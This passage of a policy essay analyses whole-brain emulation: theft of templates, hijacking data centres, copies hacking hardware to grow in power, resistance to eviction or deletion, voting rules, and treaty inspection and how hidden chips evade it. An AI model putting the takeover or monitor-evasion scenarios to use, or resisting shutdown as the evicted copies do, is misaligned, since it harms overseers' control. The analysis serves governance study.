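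Critics made a stronger version of this argument in 2026. They accept that a faithful human emulation could be very valuable, but argue that researchers would be able to imitate parts of the brain long before they had one, and that AI companies would be best placed to use that knowledge. The parts that make people good at solving problems may also be easier to copy than everything that makes them humane. If a project used machine learning to fill gaps in its brain model, the result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else. On this view, emulation research does harm until it has almost completely succeeded, and most projects will stop well short of that. They doubt that secrecy would solve the problem, because the work is too large and difficult for one isolated team.

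One reply is that whole-brain mapping should be an exception. The cortex seems to use much the same learning method throughout, so anyone who wants to copy that method can already study a small piece of cortex. Human drives such as compassion and loneliness depend on a few thousand distinct groups of cells deeper in the brain, and researchers need much larger maps to find all of those groups. A complete map might teach people more about giving AI decent motives than about making it more capable. The critics answer that funders have a poor record of predicting which research will be helpful and which harmful. But their argument was mainly about projects that aim at a full human emulation, and the two sides agree about those.

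The amounts at stake may be very small. The 2026 memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. It also estimates the benefit in the most favourable case, where governments have halted AI development and are waiting for emulations to help make it safe. Suppose the emulations take T months to build and the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. Having them Δ months earlier matters only if the halt would have collapsed in that short interval, and the chance of this is about

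hΔe^(−hT).

This chance is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo assumes that T is 12 months and that $100 million saves 0.3 months, so the chance is at most 0.9 per cent. It then uses 0.3 per cent, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal. There is perhaps a 1 per cent chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful, and having them in time might then cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction in the risk of catastrophe of 3 in a million.

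If losing a year of preparation for AGI adds more than about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, losing a day does more harm than that. Most people who worry about AI would probably say that losing a year adds more than 0.1 points. All these numbers are guesses, but they make it hard to justify a crash programme on safety grounds. They are also far too small to justify stopping brain research that has medical uses.

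### What could a thief gain?

Whether emulation came early or late, its owners would have to protect both their templates and their computing power.

A firm that pirates a $1,000 engineering program still has to hire an engineer to use it, but a firm that steals an engineer's template needs only chips and electricity. If an hour of her work sells for $50 and costs $10 in hardware, one copy running at five times human speed earns $200 in profit per clock hour, or about $1.75 million a year. The thief can keep adding copies until it floods the market or runs out of chips.

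Somebody who already had a template might hijack a data centre instead. Suppose better software has reduced the number of chips needed per copy to 20. A data centre with 20,000 chips could then run a thousand copies of the hijacker's own engineer, which would do 840,000 hours of work in a week. That work would sell for $42 million, while renting the chips at $2 an hour each would have cost $6.7 million. The hijacker could also delete the emulations already running there, which might include another country's officials or soldiers, without damaging the hardware.

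Stolen computing power would also be easier to turn into political power than stolen money. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that a billionaire who sets up an organisation will probably fail unless they are a good leader. But an emulation that gets a thousand times more hardware can make a thousand times more copies of itself, all with the same goal.

The owner of a hijacked data centre would probably notice quickly and could cut the power. But copying a template takes nothing away from its owner, who may never find out and can't get the copy back. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* compares an uploaded mind to money in a bank, which is also an electronic record that institutions have to protect. The comparison works better for computing power than for templates, because a bank can sometimes trace and reverse a transfer.

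The IEET article suggests protecting an uploaded mind with strong encryption, a location-finder and a function that erases it if somebody steals it. Eckersley's comments on other technologies show why this would be difficult. Engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at all times, but he said nobody did because they were inconvenient to use. He also said an operator could defeat a military drone's shutdown code by shorting a fuse or wrapping the antenna in foil. A thief who controlled the computer running a stolen emulation could similarly stop it from erasing itself.

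At first, templates would be hard to steal because of their size. A file of 3.5 million gigabytes would take about a month to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, so guards could look for unusually large transfers. An insider would have to carry out about 120 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. But if better software made emulations a thousand times smaller, a thief could send the file in under an hour, just as templates became cheap enough to run to be worth stealing.

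The thief would still have to persuade or force the engineer to work. It could also set copies to work on stealing more hardware. Salamon's talk mentions the possibility that copies of one person could take over computers by hacking and use them to gain still more power. Suppose hijackers hold C chips. Each week they capture a further fraction a of that number, while the owners recover a fraction d:

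change in C per week = (a − d) × C.

If a is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the number of stolen chips grows by 30 per cent a week, and 20,000 become 10 million in about 24 weeks. If a is 0.2 and d is 0.5, the thieves lose half their chips in two weeks. These rates are invented, but they show why Eckersley and Sandberg emphasise the balance between attackers and defenders so strongly. A modest change in that balance could turn chip theft from an expensive nuisance into a way of conquering countries.

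### What if attackers always win?

One of Eckersley and Sandberg's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum. In that scenario, a small country with excellent hackers could take over a large country's emulated workforce overnight, so having the most chips wouldn't give a state lasting power. Each government would have reason to break into its rivals' systems before they broke into its own. Eckersley warned in 2015 that groups of emulations might attack first if they feared each other, and that the fighting could escalate in ways nobody anticipated.

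Governments could disconnect their data centres from the outside world. This would protect emulations that did research or planning, but those that sold services or controlled drones would need some connection. A rival could still bribe the human staff of an isolated data centre.

If defenders usually win, chips are much more like factories. A state can gain power by building or buying more of them, but this takes time and other states can see it happening. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe in this case. It might still be unsafe for some people, because secure computers would also protect a dictator's loyal police from sabotage and make it very hard for an enslaved copy to escape.

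AI could help both attackers and defenders. In the Firefox test of October 2026, an open-weight model turned newly published security fixes into working attacks. Defenders can use machine-checked proofs to rule out certain mistakes in a program. Human experts have sometimes needed years to write such proofs for one system, so defenders would gain a lot if AI made them much quicker to write. But a proof can't stop an employee from selling a password, and it covers only the properties that somebody thought to check.

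A participant in the forum thread suggested that if AI came before emulation, a capable AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily. Defenders would have AI too, and could use it to check their software before connecting it to anything. It seems most likely that a few carefully built data centres would become very hard to break into while many ordinary ones remained vulnerable. A rich state could then protect its emulated workers if it was willing to pay for good security and accept the inconvenience. Small firms and poor countries might have to rent space in someone else's secure data centre.

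### What should developers publish?

If computers are secure, openness should make a monopoly less likely. Several groups could develop emulation at about the same time, each on its own hardware, and governments would know more about their rivals' progress. Outsiders could also look for mistakes in the models. Eckersley raised a similar concern about AI in 2015, noting that most development took place privately in large companies and might concentrate power. He thought openness could reduce that risk, but said people should weigh this benefit against any dangers openness creates.

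Open development is more dangerous if computers are insecure. A stolen template is useless without software to run it, and an open project would have given everyone that software. People who worry more about reckless users than about monopolies might therefore prefer a single, heavily regulated developer. A rule against dangerous changes to emulated minds, for example, works only if everyone who can make them obeys it.

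But a closed project depends on the same security. If attackers can steal templates from a well-guarded laboratory, they can probably steal its software too. Secrecy would then keep the method from honest competitors and unskilled criminals, but not from the most capable intelligence agencies. So poor security weakens the case for openness without making secrecy a good alternative.

A project could also be open about its methods without publishing any templates. Eckersley and Sandberg recommend open science and free software, neither of which requires publishing a human template. An AI company that publishes a model's weights gives away the worker itself, but an emulation laboratory could publish its software, let others test it on flies and mice, and keep every human template secure.

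For now, openness poses little risk to the balance of power, because nobody can get a workforce from a map of a fly's brain. Critics who think partial emulations will speed up AI would still prefer some of this work to stay private. Deciding whether to publish will be much harder once somebody has software that can run a human scan. Publication can't be undone, so it would make sense to decide about that software separately, when there is better evidence on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

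## What rules could one country set for copying, owning and representing emulated workers?

Once somebody can run a scanned human brain, every government will have to decide who owns the copies, how many anyone may make and whether they can vote. A country could probably keep its voting rules, since they would barely reduce its output. Limits on copying would be much harder to keep because breaking them would be so profitable.

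### Property, tenants or citizens?

Emulations will probably start out as property unless legislators act first. Courts treat software as property, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against giving AI legal personhood. A judge would still have to decide whether an emulation counts as AI. Companies are legal persons, so the law can give rights to things that aren't human. But a company can act only through people, whereas an emulation could sign a contract or give evidence herself.

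A reply to Hanson on Econlib (2016) predicts that the law won't change much. Most people feel little sympathy for non-humans, so neither voters nor courts would see emulations as human. At first, humans would decide which brains to copy and what surroundings the copies woke up in, so they could enslave the copies.

Hanson argued in 1994 that treating emulations as property would be especially unwise, because people who live and trade together rarely attack each other, while slaves and other segregated groups have often rebelled. Property law would also protect an emulation's owner rather than the emulation. If a thief copied an emulated engineer, her owner could sue but she couldn't, even though *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that stealing a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

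Free emulations who rented their hardware, as Hanson prefers, could keep their wages and change employers, but they would lose that hardware if they couldn't pay the rent. In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Shulman asked what would happen when such emulations were evicted. Suppose one of Google's data centres runs millions of copies of Alice, a programmer who specialises in one programming language. A new language then replaces it, and copies of Bob, who knows the new language, can pay more for the chips. Shulman doubted that millions of Alices would accept eviction, since they could seek allies among other emulations who expected to be evicted next.

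Hanson answered that societies have found many ways to get people to accept death, and that owners could take precautions. They could introduce new versions gradually, so that few copies faced eviction at once, or train each family of copies for several trades. They could also fit the hardware with devices to track and disable it, or let another copy of Alice own the hardware and switch it off. Shulman replied that methods this powerful might also let a government build an obedient population and take over the world. Hanson thought this far-fetched, because lenders already repossess cars and employers already check applicants' records without creating a dictatorship.

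Hanson also mentioned a more humane option, guaranteeing evicted copies a retirement at very low speed. If leaner software had cut the cost of running a copy to between $20 and $80 an hour, running one at a thousandth of human speed might cost $175 to $700 a year. A thousand retired copies could take turns on one copy's chips, and each would experience about nine hours of life a year. An employer could pay for this indefinitely by investing $3,500 to $14,000 per copy at 5 per cent. That is cheap enough for a government to require it before anyone makes a copy, but Hanson expected places without such guarantees to have an advantage.

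Bostrom and Shulman think employers should get informed consent from any digital mind able to give it before putting it to work, but they don't think consent is enough protection. One unusually compliant person could agree to terms that almost everyone else would refuse, and employers could then copy that person to create a huge exploited underclass. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that minimum wages and safety rules may have to cover digital workers, and that a saved earlier version of a digital mind could be allowed to veto later changes to it.

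A country could go further and grant emulated workers citizenship. Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with that of real ones. Applied to people, this approach would give an emulation roughly the protections that the original person had, but some of her needs would be new. Gizmodo's article on Sandberg's work raises the questions of whether an emulation has a right to run at human speed, so that she can talk to her family, and who would own her scan. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky treats rights as an especially serious question because whoever controls a digital person's virtual surroundings could control almost everything that happens to her.

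In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) set out a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on. But they don't conclude that the law must treat the two identically. A country could protect every copy from torture, forced editing and unwanted deletion without giving each one a full vote.

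### One voter and a million copies

Suppose a country's law gives every copy of a person a vote. Before an election with 20 million voters, polls show one party ahead by 10.3 million votes to 9.7 million. A supporter of the losing party who has a scan of herself and access to a data centre could try to change the result by making copies of herself.

She could run the million copies in batches, and her party would win by 400,000 votes. If voting takes ten minutes and the copies run at five times human speed, each needs two minutes of clock time, so the hardware for one emulation could run 450 copies in succession during a 15-hour polling day. With software a thousand times more efficient than the 2026 estimate assumes, she would need between 22,000 and 89,000 chips. Renting them for the day would cost $0.7 million to $2.7 million, or at most $2.67 per vote.

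A residency rule would stop people from making copies just to vote on election day. If each copy had to run for a year before voting, the hardware would cost at least $175 billion. But copies with jobs could pay for their own hardware, so a firm that employed a million copies of one engineer would give her views a million votes without anyone planning it.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who makes such minds. Their *Propositions* are tentative and leave many details open. They are the outline of an abandoned book, according to a reply in *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. The table applies some possible rules to the election. For the last rule, it assumes that 500,000 other emulations already live in the country and that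 parties win seats in proportion to their votes.

| Rule | What the million copies would gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 1 million votes | her party wins |
| At most ten copies per person | 10 votes, since the rest would be illegal | no change |
| Copies share the original's vote | nothing | no change |
| Humans elect 200 of 250 seats | 33 of the other 50 seats | her party wins at least 130 seats |

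**Limits on copying.** Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that governments would ration births with permits, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Either policy could work for copies, but a bond would limit copying less as hardware got cheaper. If the bond covered a year's running costs, a million copies would tie up $175 billion at first, but only $1.75 billion after costs had fallen another hundredfold.

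A limit of ten copies per person would also mean that an employer who wanted a million emulated engineers needed 100,000 different people to agree to a scan. Many more families would earn something from their templates, and the copies would have fewer blind spots in common. But the employer would lose much of the benefit of copying only the best engineer, and could not afford 100,000 scans until scanning became very cheap.

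Hanson objected in the 2008 debate that limits on copying harm the people who would otherwise have existed, since they would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. Shulman answered that people who don't exist yet can't take part in today's deals. Much depends on whether possible people have any claim to be created, and a government could reasonably give more weight to its existing citizens.

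**Shared votes.** Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who copies herself might have to share her voting power with the copies, so a million copies and their original would have one vote between them. This removes any reason to make copies to sway an election, and it costs employers nothing.

Sharing one vote among all copies of a person could also leave most of the workforce with almost no say. If 20 million emulations came from 300 people, they would share 300 votes, against 20 million for the humans. A copy who had worked and paid taxes for decades, and disagreed with her original about everything, would still have only a tiny fraction of a vote. Hanson suggested that large families of copies might instead choose representatives to sit in the legislature, which would give them a voice but leave open how many seats they should get.

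A country could let copies gain full votes as they get older, as children do. But a copy running at five times human speed would live through 18 years in 3.6 calendar years, so this would delay a takeover by less than one parliamentary term. The rule also depends on there being a human original, so it would not cover AI systems that were not copied from a human voter, which could be far more numerous.

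**A fixed bloc for humans.** Reserving most of the seats for humans would stop emulations from winning complete control. But in the example, humans are closely divided, so the million copies can still decide the election by winning most of the emulations' seats. The country would have to combine the bloc with shared votes or a limit on copying.

Bostrom and Shulman don't propose such a bloc, although they suggest that humans might keep a fixed share of the world's resources. They test rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. Shared votes pass this test fairly well, because a human who could duplicate himself would presumably have to accept them too. A permanent human majority does worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that privileges for humans could resemble doctrines of racial supremacy. They say that very different minds might justify different treatment,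 but whole brain emulations are too similar to us for that reason to apply.

They also consider ensuring that most new digital minds want to protect human rights and property. A government could do this with emulations by choosing sympathetic templates, but it could choose supporters of the ruling party in the same way.

### What would people live on?

To gain from emulation, most people would need to already own more than their ability to work when it arrives. Hanson suggested in 1994 that, besides saving, they could trade part of their future wages for shares in an investment fund. He warned that tax breaks for home ownership discourage this by encouraging families to put most of their savings into one house.

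Suppose a $100,000 fund pays its owner $5,000 a year, and the payments grow as fast as the economy. The fund would pay $50,000 a year after about six years in Hanson's main growth calculation, but only after 20 years if computer prices fall so slowly that the economy grows by 12 per cent a year. A worker who lost her job on the first day would need another income until then, and people without savings would get nothing.

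Hanson has also argued for insurance against machines taking most jobs. It would pay out only if that happened, so a worker could buy much more protection per dollar than by saving for every possible future. The insurer would owe money to everyone at once, so it would have to hold assets that would gain value then, such as chips, power stations and land. People would also have to buy the policies early, because once wages began to fall, insurance would cost nearly as much as it paid out.

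A government could save on its citizens' behalf or pay everyone a basic income. But if each copy of an emulation had an equal claim, the payments could quickly become too small for humans to live on. Suppose a country of 40 million people can afford to pay each of them $20,000 a year. If it acquires 400 million emulations and divides the same budget equally, everyone gets about $1,800. That might keep an emulation running on very cheap hardware, but a human could not live on it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a country would have to favour humans, limit copying, or do some of both.

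They think a compromise could still be generous because the economy might become so large. In one version, humans get 0.01 per cent of all resources and digital minds get the rest. That share might eventually make everyone rich, but if income followed the same split, it would be disastrous at first, because the world economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before humans had as much as they do now. That would take 20 years if output doubled every 18 months, and 74 years if it doubled every 5.6 years. They later suggest that humans might keep 10 per cent, which would require only tenfold growth and take 5 to 19 years at those rates.

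Taxing computing power is one way to pay for such a share. If a country has 10 million H100-equivalents that rent for $2 an hour, the chips' owners collect about $175 billion a year. A 20 per cent tax would raise $35 billion, or nearly $900 for each of 40 million residents. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the tax would be fairly easy to collect at first. But it would also fall on medical research and every other use of the chips. It would also miss most of the profit from a scarce template, and that profit might be several times the cost of the hardware.

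Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2020, AI firms would promise to give away part of their profits if these ever became enormous, for example above 1 per cent of world output. Firms might sign because the promise costs them nothing unless their profits grow that large.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a firm has promised to pay out a fifth of any profits above 1 per cent of world output. If it made $2 trillion in profit, it would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world. If ten firms made $1 trillion each, none of them would owe anything, although together they would have made five times as much. The clause therefore works best if one firm gets far ahead, which is also when a court would find it hardest to make the firm pay. A computing tax would collect money in either case, so the clause can't replace it, though a country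 could use both.

Hanson pointed out that if each copy counts as a person, a tax on copies takes money from the poor and gives it to people who are much richer. Emulations with full votes might well repeal the tax.

### Who may copy a soldier?

A government could staff its army and police with copies of one loyal person. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise and control any AI security force. A law could also limit what share of a force can be emulated soldiers copied from the same person.

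Suppose each person who might be copied has a 10 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order to arrest the opposition. If all the soldiers are copies of one person, there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole army obeys. If they are copies of 20 people in equal numbers, and each group decides independently, the chance that more than half the army obeys is less than one in a million. However, the chance that at least one group obeys rises to 88 per cent. Limiting the share of soldiers copied from one person therefore helps only if the other soldiers are free to intervene.

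If the president chose everyone to be scanned, their emulations wouldn't decide independently. Parliament, the courts and the opposition could each nominate some of the people, and starting new copies could require approval from more than one of these bodies. If scanning and training one person cost $10 billion, 20 people would cost $200 billion, so a government might have to begin with fewer or retrain emulations it had already made for other work.

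A soldier reset to an earlier state can't testify about the orders she received after that point. A law could require the army to save every soldier's final state so that investigators could question her later. After a thousandfold reduction in size, each saved state would take up about 3,500 gigabytes, and eight would fit on a large hard drive. Bostrom and Shulman already recommend, for moral reasons, storing the final states of advanced AI systems where possible.

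Ordinary punishment may not deter copies who are willing to die for a cause. Bostrom and Shulman suggest punishing whoever made them or obstructing the cause. Hanson's 1994 article mentions holding all copies of a person responsible for what any of them does. If the penalty were a fine, a family of copies could insure against it, and the insurer would have a reason to watch for members likely to break the law. A fine might work for fraud, but a group that had seized the government wouldn't have to pay it.

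### Would the rules survive cheating and competition?

Hanson thinks mild enforcement could support only mild restrictions. In 2008 he predicted that, without harsh worldwide enforcement, the wealth available from cheap copies would create "a sprawling, unruly black market". A ban would leave many emulations working illegally and unable to go to the police when somebody mistreated them.

Suppose a ban on copying keeps the price of an engineer's work at $50 an hour. An illegal copy whose hardware costs $10 an hour would then earn her owner $1.75 million a year, the same as a stolen one. If the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of catching the owner each year, the fine has to exceed $17.5 million to make the crime unprofitable. If the government instead allows copying but taxes it at $2 per hour of work, competition brings the price down to about $12, and an owner who evades the tax gains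 only $88,000 a year. A fine of just under $900,000 would be enough to deter that. This supports Hanson's preference for taxes over bans, although legal copying would also drive down the human wages that a ban was meant to protect.

Enforcement would be easiest in the early years. At 20,000 chips per emulation and 700 watts per chip, one illegal copy would use 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. After a thousandfold improvement in software, a copy would need only 20 chips and 14 kilowatts, and somebody could run one in a garage.

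Bostrom and Shulman propose that governments inspect private computers using a digital mind with full access to them. The inspector would report any crime and then lose its memory of everything else. Its code could be published so both sides could check how it worked. This would protect privacy better than a human search, but the government would still have to find the computer, and the owner would have to trust that the inspector was running the published code.

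A country with strict rules could also fall behind one without them, as Shulman warned. How far it fell behind would depend on how much the rules slowed its growth and how fast economies were growing. Suppose two countries start out equal and one's rules cut its growth rate by a fifth. If the other grows by 12 per cent a year, it will be 24 per cent larger after ten years, a gap the stricter country could probably tolerate. If the other grows by 45 per cent a year, it will be 90 per cent larger after ten years. In the unlikely event that the other doubles every month, it will be three and a half times as large after only one year.

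Shared votes hold up well against both objections, because they don't reduce output and an illegal copy who can't register gains nothing politically. Prepaid retirement would add very little to the cost of a copy who worked for years, but a great deal to the costs of an employer who created and deleted thousands of copies a day. A strict limit on copying would come under pressure first, because owners would gain the most by breaking it or moving their chips abroad. Bostrom and Shulman advise the most ethically concerned countries and developers not to adopt rules so burdensome that they can no longer compete, and prefer that several countries act together.

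Owners can't easily move a power station out of a country, and many would accept a tax in exchange for cheap electricity and courts that protect their templates. Competition from AI within the country may be stronger than competition from other countries. If employers had to pay emulations a minimum wage and fund their retirement but had no such costs for AI that did the same work, they would switch to AI. The rules would then protect the remaining emulations fairly well but not humans' wages, so any tax meant to support humans would also have to cover the computing power that AI uses.

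## What could states agree on, and how could they check it?

If countries avoid strict rules on emulated workers because they fear falling behind, they could adopt the rules together. Each would want proof that the others were following them. Inspectors could probably count most of the world's AI chips, which would limit how many digital workers each country could run. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips were doing, and they would miss small hidden sites.

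### Why count chips and not copies?

A treaty that allowed each country 100,000 emulated workers would be nearly impossible to check, because owners can start, pause or delete copies at any time, including just before an inspection. A head count also ignores speed, and one copy running at five times human speed does the work of five at human speed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that monitoring every running copy of an AI model is similarly hard, because inspectors first have to know that each one exists. They find it promising to keep the model's file inside a secure data centre and monitor that data centre closely. This could work for an emulated worker's template too, but only if nobody had already taken a copy of it out.

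Chips are easier to count because they are expensive and few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. One of their reasons is that developers are getting better at spreading the training of an AI model over many sites, so no single building has to be very large.

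The first emulations couldn't be spread out like that. By the 2026 hardware estimate, the 10,000 to 40,000 chips of an emulation running at human speed have to finish a step together every 100 microseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels only about 20 kilometres in that time, so the chips would have to be within a few kilometres of each other.

But a limit on chips doesn't determine how many emulated workers a country can run. If two countries have 10 million chips each and one finds a way to run emulations on a tenth of the hardware, it gets ten times the workforce, and an inspector counting chips wouldn't notice. The two could agree to lower the limit as software improved, but each would have to admit how good its software had become.

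### How would an inspection work?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan so far, a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from developing AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check that nobody was doing it in secret.

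A treaty on digital workers would need a different central rule. The draft restricts the training of new models but lets existing ones keep running, and models replace people by running. However, the system for finding and monitoring chips could be much the same.

Governments would first declare their chips. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits. Future chips might report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. But a cheat who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

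Finding out what the chips do is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features inside the chips, which keep a record of their activity
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying.

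Much of the checking would be accounting for how chips are used. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours each week. If the owner can prove what 90 per cent of them were used for, 1.68 million remain unexplained. That is enough to run one emulation on 20,000 chips for 84 hours. If software became a thousand times more efficient, the same chip-hours could run 500 copies all week.

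Inspectors could check a declared AI job by repeating part of it on a computer that both sides trusted and comparing the results. Repeating an emulation's work would mean starting another copy of the person and having her live through the same hours. The inspectors would also need her saved state, which would contain everything she knew, so a government might allow this for a bookkeeper but probably not for a weapons designer.

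Limiting the connections between chips would be less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can run an AI model that answers in text, but it can't usefully join a large training run. Nor could it help run an early emulation, which would need thousands of chips to exchange signals constantly. Countries could therefore block the first emulations without giving up their AI services. Once an emulation needed only 10 to 40 chips, however, each group could run three to twelve copies.

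Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in a system with all six layers, but the technical layers need much more research before they would withstand a state determined to cheat. The human layers are ready sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They would work badly against the kind of project Shulman feared, in which copies of a few scanned loyalists do most of the work, because nobody would resign in disgust and inspectors might have only the copies to interview.

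### What would inspectors miss?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task of checking an agreement into keeping monitored chips under control, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of hardware needed to break the agreement falls.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000-chip detection limit rests on that single test, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say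 inspectors couldn't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

Sales records give a rough idea of how many advanced AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that owned them. Inspectors could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for. The table shows how many emulated workers hidden chips could run.

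| Hidden chips | Emulations, 2026 estimate | Emulations, software 1,000 times leaner | Copies of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | none | at most 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 100 | none | 2 to 10 | 6 to 12 |
| 10,000 | at most 1 | 250 to 1,000 | 625 to 1,250 |
| 1 million | 25 to 100 | 25,000 to 100,000 | 62,500 to 125,000 |

At first, then, a site large enough to run even one emulation would be about large enough to see by satellite. That would be a good time to agree on a treaty, because cheating would be difficult and would gain very little. After a thousandfold improvement, a country with a million hidden chips could run up to 100,000 copies. If they worked without rest at five times human speed, they would do the work of about 2 million full-time employees. That wouldn't transform a large country's economy, but it would be enough to staff a very large weapons laboratory.

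AI copies already need so little computing power that a useful number of them can be hidden. If most digital workers are AIs, as seems likely, inspectors may never be able to catch nearly every violation.

### Export controls as a limit on a rival's workforce

Without a treaty, a country can still try to limit the chips a rival gets. The United States has done this to China for several years by requiring a licence to export advanced chips. Until November 2026, the controls had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the user. This gap would matter just as much for emulated workers, since a government could rent a data centre abroad, run its copies there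 and have them send their work home.

A new American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

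The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A customer can't avoid it by splitting a job between linked data centres, because the rule adds up their capacity. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). On today's estimates, 750 chips would run about 47 to 94 copies of a leading AI model but less than a tenth of one emulation.

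Two Chinese developers may take longer to release new models, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually has about six months between major releases. It thinks this could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, because capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

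These forecasts were made within weeks of the rule taking effect, and chips are only part of the explanation. Both developers were already being delayed because American companies had got better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Some data centres can also continue their existing services until 17 February 2027 while they seek permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Still, a year between releases would be a substantial delay when Chinese models have been only a few months behind.

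The main objection to export controls is that they worsen the rivalry they are supposed to manage. Because they limit only one side, a Chinese leader could reasonably conclude that the United States wants a permanent advantage, and would then have more reason to race or strike first. They also encourage China to make its own chips. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose by 2,850 per cent in the first half of 2026. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing blocked the imports to protect those chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Analysts who spoke to Lin think Huawei's chips may partly fill the gap by 2027, although they expect Chinese models to fall further behind first.

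Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make inspection easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to it. But if China builds a complete chip industry of its own, inspectors can no longer track most new chips by watching a handful of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. They would also need access to Chinese factories. The controls therefore seem most useful for gaining a few years in which to negotiate, and a treaty would be harder to check if governments wasted those years.

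An agreed ratio might provoke less hostility than a ban. An American rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) already sets a similar ratio unilaterally, limiting licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The American and Chinese governments could negotiate such a ratio for all advanced chips, including China's own. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could lift some of its blanket restrictions if it could check how customers used exported chips.

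### Could copies from both sides do the inspecting?

A country may refuse inspections because a human inspector who looks for hidden chips will also see, and remember, where the defences are. Shulman proposed a way around this in the 2010 paper on superorganisms. Each of two hostile states would supply copies of someone it trusted, and the copies would form joint inspection teams. They would run inside a program that was designed to protect them from tampering and whose code anyone could read. All would see the same pictures and measurements, and any one of them could warn the world about a violation. Their messages would be public and short enough to prevent hidden codes. Both states would regularly restore the inspectors from an earlier backup, erasing their memory of what they had seen.

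An AI inspector could also forget what it saw, but neither state could easily be sure whose side it was on. If the inspectors were emulations, each state would have chosen and tested at least one of them itself.

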